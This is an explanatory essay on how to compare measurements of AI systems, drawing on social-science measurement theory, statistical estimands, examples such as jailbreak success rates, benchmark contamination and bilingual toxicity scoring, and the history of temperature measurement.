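# Why applying different measurement procedures need not invalidate measurements of AI systems

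## What is being compared when two AI systems are measured?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. Much of this work produces a number. For example, a laboratory tests a language model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and reports the share of correct answers, or a company reads a sample of its search assistant's replies and reports how many insult somebody. People then use the numbers to compare one model with another, this year's version with last year's, or the French service with the English one.

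AI systems are often measured by different procedures. For example, one model may have web search during the test while the other does not, or a person may score one set of replies and a program the other. Some researchers who borrow from the social sciences think such results can still be compared, provided that the measurements share an explicit definition of what they measure and each procedure is a sound way of measuring it. They also hold that using an identical procedure does not guarantee that results are comparable. To judge this argument, we first need to know what the results are meant to measure.

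### From a word to a number

Some numbers are not worth comparing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of the sevens in a bicycle's serial number. Anyone can count them without error, but comparing the counts teaches us nothing about bicycles. Length and mass, which have agreed units, are at the other extreme. Most of what people want to know about AI systems lies in between. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which can be measured directly, with a model's capability. Capability is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that one can only infer from other things, and the paper adds that every such inference carries some error.

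Political scientists have the same trouble with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, dealt with it by separating four levels. The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. Below it are the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition that a researcher picks from that range, then the scoring procedure, and finally the scores themselves, such as a 5 out of 10 for a particular country. Researchers also work back up the levels, using scores to revise a definition. Some Central and South American countries scored high under procedural definitions of democracy, which are based on elections, even though the army kept whole areas of policy out of the elected government's control. Scholars found those scores implausible and amended the definition to require that an elected government also have reasonable power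 to rule.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In their terms, systematization means turning a background concept into a definition, operationalization means turning that definition into a measurement procedure, and application means using the procedure to obtain measurements. They also add interrogation, which means checking whether the procedure and measurements are any good. A measurement procedure here is everything the evaluators do to get the number, from choosing test items to the final averaging.

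Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every understanding of "demeaning", so the evaluators have to narrow it. They might first limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they might adopt a definition from the linguist Su Lin Blodgett, under which demeaning text carries "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers using this definition could still sort the same hundred sentences quite differently, so the evaluators go to the research literature for linguistic patterns they can look for in a text. These include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and calling for its members to be treated like animals.

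Each pattern then gets an indicator, a variable that records how many times the pattern occurs in one output of the system. The last part of the definition is a rule for combining the indicators, and here the rule is addition. If $x_{jk}$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in output $j$, the amount of demeaning text in that output is

$$d_j = \sum_k x_{jk},$$

and the total for a set of outputs is the sum of the $d_j$. At this point the concept is fully systematized, and nobody has yet read a single output.

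Operationalization includes choosing who or what does the counting. Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of human annotators: sociolinguists, who know how to spot linguistic patterns; members of the groups in question, who bring their own experience; and crowdworkers, who cost less but need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to expose ambiguities. A classifier, a program trained to detect the same patterns, can do the counting instead. Human annotation and classification differ in cost and in the errors they produce, but here both measure the same quantity, the sum $d_j$, so if their counts disagree, at least one is wrong.

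A seemingly smaller change, from counts to yes-or-no labels, harms the comparison more than replacing annotators with a classifier. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter treatment of the example, uses the same kind of patterns, but its classifier labels each output yes or no instead of giving it a count. In an invented example, two systems each produce ten outputs. The first system has five demeaning patterns, all in one output, and the second has three outputs with one pattern each. The first system is worse by the count, 5 to 3, but the second is worse by the share of outputs with any demeaning text, 30% to 10%. Both rankings are correct because the yes-or-no labels changed the quantity being measured, whereas replacing annotators changed only how it was estimated.

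### Four blanks to fill in

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) write every measurement task as "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". For a tutoring program, the task might be to measure average performance (the amount) in mathematical reasoning (the concept) on standardized questions (the instances) from the mathematics section of the Korean CSAT exam (the population). They argue that evaluators have often criticized each other's vague concepts but have paid too little attention to the other three parts.

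Their longer example is ChatSearch, an imaginary conversational search engine. Through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, its developers have learned that it can stereotype people. The developers now want to know how large the problem is for users.

| Blank | Entry for ChatSearch | What a definition has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Prevalence | A share of responses, or a count of stereotypes? |
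| Concept | Stereotyping | Which statements about a group qualify? |
| Instances | ChatSearch responses | The response alone, or the response together with the user's query? |
| Population | Typical user interactions | Whose use, and over what period? |

The third row matters because the same sentence can read as stereotyping on its own and as something else once the query is in view. The developers are most likely to go wrong on the fourth row, because they already have red-teaming results and could simply calculate the percentage from those. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this would vastly overestimate how common stereotyping is in ordinary use. This is because red-teamers pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble.

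According to Wallach and colleagues, the right population to sample depends on the purpose of the measurement, so it is not always ordinary use. Someone who wants to know whether a typical user is more likely to encounter demeaning text or stereotyping text needs a sample of typical use, while someone building a tool to suppress such text may learn more from adversarial use. Even a clearly defined population can be hard to sample. A system that has not launched has no ordinary use, and replaying queries from an older product is a poor substitute because what a user types next depends on what the system has just said. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, but they then have to show that the simulated users resemble real ones.

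### The quantity and the evidence for it

The template separates what statisticians call the estimand, the quantity one wants to know for a stated population, from the estimate, the number a procedure yields as evidence about it. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* says that all quantitative research must state its estimand in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain the pair with a medical trial. Of the patients on a new treatment, 65% are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. As a description of the people in the trial this is beyond dispute. Doctors care about future patients, however, and for them the relevant quantities are

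$$\alpha_T = \mathbb{E}[Y^T(3)] \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_C = \mathbb{E}[Y^C(3)],$$

where $Y^T(3)$ is 1 if a patient on the new treatment survives three years and 0 otherwise, $Y^C(3)$ is the same for the standard treatment, and the average runs over the whole patient population. The 0.65 and the 0.40 are estimates of these. To call the new treatment "superior" is a further claim again, because it assumes that three-year survival is what matters and that side effects and cost do not outweigh it.

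Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial would not help, because the estimands do not match. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require that any two scores have estimands that are meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each score validly measure its own estimand.

If evaluators have defined an outside population in advance, using a different sample changes the estimate, and possibly its bias, but does not automatically change the estimand, the target quantity. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) states this rule in nearly the same terms. Suppose red-teaming ChatSearch produces a figure of 20%. That figure is a badly biased estimate for ordinary use but may be a good one for adversarial use. If the developers never wrote down which they meant to measure, no one can tell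 whether the 20% is wrong.

Even a single accuracy score can be read in two ways. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two readings of the share of correct answers. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider pool of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark could have included other questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The same answers can therefore show that one model is better on the benchmark without showing which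 is better on similar questions in general.

### Two kinds of error

An estimate can differ from its estimand because of random error, which pushes repeated measurements in different directions, or systematic error (bias), which pushes them all the same way. A procedure with little random error is reliable. Adcock and Collier report two usages of "validity". Some methodologists take validity to concern only bias, so noisy scores can be valid if they are right on average. Others think validity also requires reliability, so they don't call very noisy scores valid. Adcock and Collier leave the question open and focus on systematic error, as do Chouldechova and colleagues.

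The difference matters because more data fixes only one of the two. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ChatSearch stereotypes in 1% of ordinary responses and in 20% of responses to red-team prompts. A sample of 10,000 red-team responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.4 percentage points. If the developers reported 20%, give or take 0.8 points, as the rate in ordinary use, they would be wrong by a factor of twenty. A random sample of 400 ordinary responses would have a slightly larger standard error, about 0.5 points, but would be far more useful to them.

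Evaluators often skip even the easier check. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Those tools deal mainly with random error. A narrow interval around a biased figure can make the bias more misleading, because the figure looks precise.

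### Arguing about the definition or about the procedure

Adcock and Collier distinguish two objections someone might have to a score of 5 out of 10 for Mexico's democracy before 2000. The first is that the procedure fails to capture the definition in use. As an example, they cite Paxton, who observed that several prominent scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but scored countries on whether men could vote. The second is that the definition itself is wrong, for instance because it covers elections and leaves out social and economic outcomes. Adcock and Collier count only the first as a question of measurement validity. The second is a real objection, but checking scores against the existing definition cannot settle it.

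People can dispute either the definition of demeaning text or the procedure used to measure it. A reader might object that the definition's list of patterns omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". People with no technical training can raise objections of this kind, and they ought to have the chance to do so. An auditor might find a bug in the procedure that drops one pattern from the total.

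When evaluators skip systematization, the two arguments become hard to tell apart. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping that go from a loose definition more or less straight to crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves such matters as whether a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype. If two of them disagree, it could be carelessness or it could be a difference of opinion about what the word means, and the labels alone give no clue which. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles in their review did define what they set out to measure, but they judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. (Sorting benchmarks this way is itself a judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement over all the categorical questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance,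 came to 0.524.)

Definition and procedure are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Wallach and colleagues concede that cost and feasibility often lead evaluators to revise the definition, and a team that drops a pattern because its annotators cannot spot it has changed the estimand, whatever its reasons. Most of this work on AI also comes from one overlapping group of researchers, many of them at Microsoft Research, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scheme works when others use it.

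Definitions change, and counts can change with them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) finds that Blodgett's definition of demeaning does not fully specify how it appears in language, and offers a new one. On the paper's account, both demeaning and stereotyping set a group apart from others, but stereotyping also treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. The claim that gay men are not very masculine is then stereotyping. Under the older definition, it could plausibly count as demeaning as well, because the association is offensive. A team that switched to the new definition could therefore report less demeaning text from the same system, with the same outputs and annotators, only because the definition had changed.

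## Why is an identical procedure neither necessary nor sufficient?

The team that changed its definition of demeaning text kept the same outputs and annotators, but it still got two numbers that it should not compare. In an appendix to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues claim more broadly that using the same measurement procedure in two settings is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. They give one example in which different procedures produce results that can be validly compared, and another in which the same procedure produces invalid results. One counterexample is enough to refute each requirement, but because both examples are hypothetical, they don't show how often such cases occur.

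### What a procedure contributes

The paper is mainly about jailbreaking, which means disguising a harmful request or changing a system's settings so that the system complies when it would normally refuse. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, attack a system with each one, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the attack worked. They use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another or that one attack is stronger.

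Chouldechova and colleagues ask what an attack success rate is an estimate of. They define the estimand through a threat model, which consists of a criterion $s$ for what counts as a harmful response, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. If the attacker gets one attempt per request, the estimand for a system $L$ is

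$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P); P) = 1\big],$$

the probability that the system responds harmfully to a request $P$ from that distribution. The formula contains neither the list of requests that the researchers actually used nor the judge, the person, rule or model that decided whether each response was harmful. Those belong to the procedure. The list stands in for $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge stands in for $s$, so two teams with different lists and different judges can still be estimating the same $\alpha$.

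The rest of the argument is easier to follow with a line of algebra, which is not in the paper. Call the two reported rates $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each equals its estimand plus some bias $b$ and some random error $e$, so

$$A_1 - A_2 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

The claim that one system is safer than another is a claim about $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. Once the evaluators have fixed the two estimands, the choice of procedure affects only the other two brackets. Using the same procedure for both systems helps if it makes $b_1$ and $b_2$ equal, because they then cancel.

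Using the same procedure on two AI systems doesn't guarantee equal bias, because the bias of an evaluation depends on what the evaluators apply it to. It can be small for one system and large for the next, or small in English and large in French. A kitchen scale that always reads 100 grams heavy can still show which of two bags weighs more, and if every measurement procedure had a constant bias like that, it would make sense to insist on one procedure for everybody. Two different procedures can also both have little bias, so a fair comparison doesn't require an identical procedure.

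Researchers have to define what a procedure is meant to measure before they can estimate its bias. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the example of mathematical ability, which they have to define for a particular purpose and context before they can check a test against it.

### The benchmark in the training data

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical example to argue that an identical procedure is not sufficient for a valid comparison. A team tests its system on a validated benchmark with fixed questions. Several months later, the team runs the same benchmark on a new version and calculates the score in the same way. Unknown to the evaluators, the developers had included the benchmark in the new version's training data. The evaluators followed the same procedure both times, but they can no longer use the benchmark to compare the two versions.

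Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 820, but both would get 70% on fresh questions of the same kind. The estimands are equal, the old score has no bias, and the new score has a bias of 12 percentage points, which accounts for the whole apparent gain. A longer benchmark would not remove this bias if the developers had trained on all of it.

In NIST's terms, though, the 82% is the new version's correct benchmark accuracy. It is wrong only as a measure of generalized accuracy (performance on similar questions), which it badly overstates. Most people who read benchmark scores care about generalized accuracy, so it's natural to call the score invalid.

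The benchmark in this example was valid at first and became invalid because the system changed. If it had been invalid from the start, the example would show only that using a bad test twice gives two bad scores. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators need to check validity again whenever they use a procedure in a new context. A new version of the same product may not look like a new context, so this sort of failure is easy to miss.

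Psychologists can face this problem even when nobody cheats and no questions leak. Chouldechova and colleagues mention the Stanford-Binet, a well-validated intelligence test for children. If some children do not speak the language of the test, their scores may not be comparable with the others', even if the examiner carefully follows the same instructions for everyone. Judges of AI outputs can also make more mistakes on one system than on another, so the paper concludes that standardizing the experimental setup "is not enough".

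Even when nothing of this kind has gone wrong, giving two systems the same test may not settle which is better. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared small language models on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of 2,365 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points when two solved examples preceded each question. In each comparison, both models got the same prompts, and their scores were averaged over the same 16 combinations of wording and answer order. Both gaps were too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions.

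Llama's drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented the two solved examples as earlier turns in a chat. The prompt's layout therefore seems to have caused the drop, and the same layout affected the two models differently. Li and Ni treat accuracy with no examples and accuracy with two as separate estimands, so on their view both rankings are correct. But an evaluator who had run only one of the tests, on identical terms for both models, would have had no evidence of the other ranking.

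### Toxic speech in English and French

To argue that an identical procedure is not necessary, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine measuring toxic speech from a system in Canada, where English and French are both official languages. The evaluators need one definition of toxic speech for the whole country, but different procedures for the two languages and cultural contexts, if only because the procedures have to be in different languages.

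Suppose an English service and a French service each give 10,000 responses, and 200 of each (2%) are toxic. The evaluators have a list of English expressions that flags 150 of the 200 toxic English responses and no non-toxic ones. When they run the same list on the French responses, it flags only the 10 that happen to contain English insults. The measured toxicity rate is 1.5% for the English service and 0.1% for the French service, and the whole gap comes from using an identical procedure. If French speakers draw up their own list and it also catches 150, both services measure 1.5% and the evaluators correctly find no difference.

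However, the French speakers' list might be poor. If it caught only 80, the French service would score 0.8% and look nearly twice as safe as the English one, even though the evaluators had used the same definition for both. The shared definition makes it meaningful to compare the two percentages, but it does not show that either list works well.

To find this out, the evaluators have to check each procedure within its own language. Comparing the English and French scores isn't enough, because the two services might really differ. Wallach and colleagues describe one such check, convergent validity, which means agreement between procedures that are meant to measure the same concept. For example, trained annotators could count toxic responses in the French sample using the same definition. If they found many more than the list flagged, at least one of the two French procedures would be faulty.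 If the annotators used a different definition, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the procedures or both.

Even if the annotators and the list agreed perfectly, the definition itself could be too narrow. Chouldechova and colleagues say it must be broad enough to cover toxic speech as it occurs in both languages. They warn elsewhere about using a US-centric definition for a system in the United Kingdom. A Canadian team could make the same mistake by writing its definition from English examples and translating it. Its French figure might then be accurate for that definition but miss much of what French speakers find toxic.

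The Canadian example also leaves out part of what the two measurements must share. Toxic speech fills only the concept blank in the four-part template of Chouldechova and colleagues. Suppose the English team reports the share of toxic responses in ordinary use and the French team reports the share of conversations with at least one toxic response. They agree on what toxic speech is but estimate different quantities. The "same definition" that a comparison needs must therefore cover more than the concept.

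Wallach and colleagues defend separating definition from procedure by pointing to the IBM System/360, a family of 1960s computers whose designers separated the machines' logical structure from their physical construction. Machines with different hardware could run the same programs because they met the same specification. The analogy is helpful, but it makes measurements of AI systems look easier to check than they are. An engineer can test a machine by running a program whose correct output is already known, whereas a concept like toxic speech, as Wallach and colleagues stress, has no universally agreed labels to test against.

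### Identical in every relevant way

A defender of standardized testing might object that both examples are unfair. In a properly run exam, the candidates haven't seen the questions, so the new version of the system did not take the same test as the old one. The Canadian evaluators arguably used a single procedure, "have fluent speakers draw up a list that fits this definition", in two languages. If "identical procedure" means identical in every way that matters, the examples no longer show that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient.

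That is a reasonable way to use the words, but accepting it means conceding most of the argument. Which conditions matter depends on what the evaluators want to measure. Prior exposure to the material ruins a test of mathematical reasoning, but a test of how much training data a system regurgitates has to use text that was in that data. So nobody can list the relevant conditions without having the estimand in mind. Similarly, the single Canadian procedure has the definition written into it.

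Most calls for standardization are for something more concrete, such as using the same questions, settings and judge. The two counterexamples do apply to this kind of standardization.

### Coherence and validity

Chouldechova and colleagues propose replacing the requirement of an identical procedure with the two conditions from their clinical example, conceptual coherence between the estimands and measurement validity for each score. They say the two together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but they describe only the first, having comparable estimands, as necessary.

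The survival analogy shows why coherence is necessary. Suppose that with either the new treatment or the standard one, 80% of the patients alive at the start of each year are still alive at the end of it. Two-year survival is then 64% and three-year survival is 51%. If the researchers compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the new treatment looks 13 percentage points better. Both figures could be accurate, and the same hospitals could have collected them on the same forms, but the comparison would still be no evidence that the new treatment is better.

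However, estimands don't have to be identical to be comparable. Anyone who is alive after three years was also alive after two, so two-year survival on a given treatment can never be lower than three-year survival. If *three*-year survival on the new treatment were 65% and *two*-year survival on the standard one were 60%, survival would have to be higher on the new treatment at both points. The comparison is informative because we know how the two estimands are related. Chouldechova and colleagues leave room for such comparisons. When they criticize one study for comparing a rate based on a single attempt with a rate based on hundreds, they say it is unclear what anyone could conclude "without further assumptions".

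The paper also discusses estimands that differ on purpose. Researchers often report that a system is more vulnerable in one area, such as adult content, than in another, such as crime. If the requests in both areas come from real users, the comparison makes sense and shows where the system misbehaves more often in ordinary use. If the researchers made up the requests using rather arbitrary rules of thumb, one set may be harder than the other. The paper compares this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

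Validity is different, because two invalid scores can sometimes support a valid comparison. In the Canadian example with two good lists, both services scored 1.5% when the truth was 2%. Both scores were too low by the same amount, so the difference between them was correct. The same is true of the kitchen scale. But the errors don't always cancel completely. If 4% of the French responses had been toxic and the French list had still caught three quarters of them, the French score would have been 3%. The ranking would have been correct, but the gap would have been 1.5 points instead of 2.

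So a comparison can be correct without both scores being valid, which fits how the paper's main text describes the two conditions. The appendix is stricter and says that comparing measurements requires "a high degree of measurement validity". This seems too strong as a point of logic, but it is sensible practical advice, because evaluators can only rely on two biases cancelling if they have some evidence about how large each one is, and getting that evidence takes much the same work as checking validity.

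Meeting both conditions is sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but the comparison may still have no clear winner. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Two of these entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Huang found a stable winner in only 5 of the 45 possible pairs. In 39, the difference was either statistically compatible with zero or smaller than two percentage points, which Huang had chosen as the smallest difference worth caring about. When Huang used wider intervals to account for making all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. Differences between tests did not cause this uncertainty, because all the entries faced the same tasks.

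A precise definition can also be irrelevant to the claim people want to make. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Evaluators could count such responses from two systems without error and compare how often they occur, but the comparison would provide no evidence about safety. The paper therefore ties coherence to the claim in question. If evaluators want to make a claim about relative safety, comparing the estimands has to provide sound evidence about it. Two teams that agree on a definition still have to show that it suits their purpose.

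### How much the counterexamples prove

Chouldechova and colleagues write in their appendix that using different procedures, or using the same procedure in different settings, "does not invalidate our measurements". Their examples support only the weaker claim that it *need not* invalidate them. The Canadian example supports the view that a difference in procedure is not in itself a defect. But if the sentence means that such measurements are always valid, it is false, because in the paper's own example of a contaminated benchmark, the evaluators applied the same procedure to a new version of the system and the result was invalid.

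This weaker claim gives no reason to trust any particular comparison between different procedures. An earlier workshop paper by several of the same people, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2024), was much more pessimistic. It said that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". This is compatible with the later argument if it is a judgment about attack success rates as researchers currently produce them, with vague definitions and unchecked judges, but not if it means that a change of time or setting rules out comparison in principle.

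An evaluator who has a procedure that works equally well for both systems still has good reason to use it for both, because shared biases may cancel and there is only one procedure to check. The evaluators in Canada may not have such a procedure, in which case they need separate evidence that the English and French procedures are valid. There is no fixed threshold for how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues call deciding what is "sufficiently valid" one of the trickiest parts of the work, and suggest only that the standard should rise with the stakes. A team choosing which language to improve first could accept rougher evidence than a regulator deciding whether to let the French service operate.

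## Does a different procedure measure a different quantity?

The Canadian example depends on the assumption that an English list and a French list of expressions can measure the same thing. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave a reason to deny this in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". By operations he mainly meant the steps people take to measure something. Philosophers call this view operationalism. If it is correct, changing the procedure always changes the quantity measured. A shared written definition could not make the English and French results comparable, because the two lists, not the definition, would determine what "toxicity" means.

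### Bridgman's lengths

Bridgman's work had taught him to distrust familiar terms under new conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. He also drew a lesson from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but nobody before Einstein had specified how to determine whether they did.

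Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table by laying a ruler along it, and the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. They can't time light to a distant star and back, so they rely on a much longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman concluded that these are different concepts of length and, strictly speaking, need different names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the labels "length-1" for length measured with a ruler and "length-2" for length measured by timing a light pulse.

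Bridgman let scientists keep using one name for what two sets of operations measure, as long as the results agree within experimental error wherever both can be used. But he thought this agreement was only a practical reason to keep the name, not proof that both measure the same quantity.

He also thought that any detail of a procedure might matter. Someone who wants to measure a moving streetcar with a meter stick has to get on first, and Bridgman wondered whether it would make a difference if they jumped on from behind or let the car pick them up in front. Finding out would require an experiment. Such details have surprised evaluators of AI systems. In Li and Ni's tests, one model's accuracy dropped when the solved examples came in one layout but not in another.

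### What survives of operationalism

One difficulty with operationalism is that it multiplies concepts. L. J. Russell raised this objection in 1928, the year after Bridgman's book came out, and *Operationism again* still treats it as decisive because lengths measured by ruler, by triangulation and by radar would become entirely distinct concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel feared that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and no simple, unified account of nature. Bridgman, however, doubted that such an account existed, and these objections show mainly that operationalism is inconvenient.

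The philosopher Donald Gillies raised a more damaging problem. If a procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it works. A strict operationalist cannot say that the English list in the Canadian example missed 50 toxic responses, because on that view toxic responses are whatever the list flags. Realists, who hold that quantities exist independently of how people measure them, similarly argue that physicists' efforts to reduce error make sense only if there is something to be wrong about.

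The argument about AI systems does not depend on realism, though. Toxicity may well depend on what people find offensive, but evaluators can still measure it incorrectly as long as no single procedure defines the word. A written definition is enough to make such errors possible, because a procedure can fail to match it.

Bridgman admitted in 1938 that he had gone too far in equating meanings with operations. By the 1950s, psychologists who had taken up his ideas were moving to "convergent" operationism, which treats several procedures as provisional evidence about one thing. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on operationalism, thinks that many critics have missed Bridgman's point. They object that scientists can measure one concept in several ways, but this assumes that the procedures measure one concept, which is what Bridgman questioned.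 He started with a separate concept for each procedure and wanted evidence before treating two concepts as one. It is sensible to ask for such evidence before assuming that two AI benchmarks with the same name measure the same thing.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

It is hard to see how anyone could get this evidence. Suppose a maker fills one thermometer with mercury and another with a different liquid. On each, the maker marks 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into 100 equal steps. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because the maker set them that way, but in a warm bath one reads 50 and the other reads 45. To find out which liquid expands evenly, the maker would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

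Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes the same circularity for mass. Physicists need a reliable method of measuring mass to test a theory of mass, but they need some theory of mass to know whether the method is reliable. Likewise, checking that two procedures measure the same quantity seems to require another way to access that quantity.

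The physicist Ernst Mach thought that people escape the circle by choosing a standard liquid. Until they do, he argued, there is no fact about which liquid expands more evenly, so neither 50 nor 45 is wrong. Tal replies that such choices have rested on experiments. In the mid-nineteenth century, scientists based the temperature scale on the expansion of air after detailed work showed that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. They could check reproducibility without knowing the true temperature. If two thermometers with the same filling disagree in the same bath, at least one is wrong, because the bath has only one temperature. This check can rule out a fluid, but it can't prove that the chosen fluid expands evenly, because all thermometers filled with it might err in the same way.

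In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang describes how scientists improved temperature measurement through a process he calls epistemic iteration. People began by roughly ordering things from hot to cold. They then built thermoscopes, which show whether something is getting hotter but don't give a number. A thermoscope had to agree with people's sensations most of the time for them to trust it. They could then use it to correct their sensations, for example about a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer. Thermometers with numbers improved on thermoscopes. They allowed more exact tests of theories about heat, and better theories led to better thermometers.

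At every stage, scientists relied on an earlier standard and also corrected it. They worked out what temperature is and how to measure it at the same time, so they didn't need a perfect thermometer to start. A concept and its measurement can therefore depend on each other without preventing progress, but this doesn't guarantee success. Researchers could adjust a concept and its tests until they matched, and end up with a stable measure of something nobody wanted to know. This was less likely with temperature because the results also had to fit everything else people knew about heat.

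### Error or two quantities

Tal's dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), argues that readings alone can never show whether instruments disagree because of error or because they measure different quantities. If a ruler and a light pulse give different lengths for the same rod, one physicist can insist that the rod has a single length and blame an undiscovered bias, while another can trust both instruments and conclude that there are two kinds of length. Agreement does not settle the matter either, because errors can make readings of two different quantities match.

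Scientists decide by modeling each procedure, which means working out what affects the reading and by how much. Suppose the ruler is steel, one meter long, and 20°C warmer than when its maker marked it. It is now about a quarter of a millimeter too long, so its readings are slightly too short. If correcting for this makes the two results agree within their stated uncertainties, the physicists have good reason to say that both procedures measured the same length and that the ruler's reading was in error. They can also test the law of thermal expansion on other steel objects, so the correction isn't just an excuse.

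The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these views as model-based accounts of measurement. They require results to fit with background theory and to agree across instruments, environments and models. If no independently supported correction removes a disagreement, the case for two quantities gets stronger. This isn't a mechanical test, and scientists can stick with one quantity for too long or give up on it too early. But it does answer the worry about circularity, because scientists test the hypothesis that two procedures measure the same quantity along with their other hypotheses.

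### One temperature, several thermometers

The eighteenth-century English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporize mercury and melt glass. He had noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, so he built a scale on the assumption that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature above red heat. His scale began where mercury thermometers stopped working, so he could not check whether the two agreed. He later connected them through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. This conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F.

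The chemist John Frederic Daniell criticized these results with an argument that needed no thermometer. Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat, which Daniell gave as 1,077°F. But people who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel or air. Daniell was right, since silver melts at about 1,763°F, and four and a half times red heat would be more than 4,800°F.

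Chang uses the Wedgwood case to show that temperature means more than the ways of measuring it. People already knew that longer heating makes things hotter and that a hot object cools when it touches a cold one. This gave them a reason to think that the same quantity is higher in a kiln than in a living room, before they had an instrument that worked in both. This knowledge also let Daniell catch a bad conversion.

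Today's official scale, the International Temperature Scale of 1990, also uses different thermometers for different ranges. *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1990) sets out the two lowest ranges, and *The Platinum Resistance Thermometer Range of the International Temperature Scale of 1990* describes the wide range above them. Temperatures are in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero.

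| Range | What the thermometer relies on |
|---|---|
| 0.65 K to 5.0 K | Vapor pressure of helium |
| 3.0 K to 24.6 K | Helium gas |
| 13.8 K to 1,234.9 K | Electrical resistance of platinum |

Between 3.0 K and 5.0 K, and between 13.8 K and 24.6 K, two procedures give values on the same scale. Laboratories calibrate the gas and platinum thermometers at fixed points, temperatures that any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce and to which the scale assigns exact values. The freezing point of silver, for example, is the fixed point at the top of the platinum range.

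This scale defines temperature by prescribing operations, so an operationalist could claim it as a success. But its history suggests that the operations are a substitute for directly measuring thermodynamic temperature, the quantity that appears in physical theory. According to BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, the original scale of 1927 already used three standard instruments. It was meant to avoid the practical difficulties of measuring thermodynamic temperature with gas thermometers, and to replace national scales that differed from one another. Governments adopted it provisionally, until they had better data on thermodynamic temperature.

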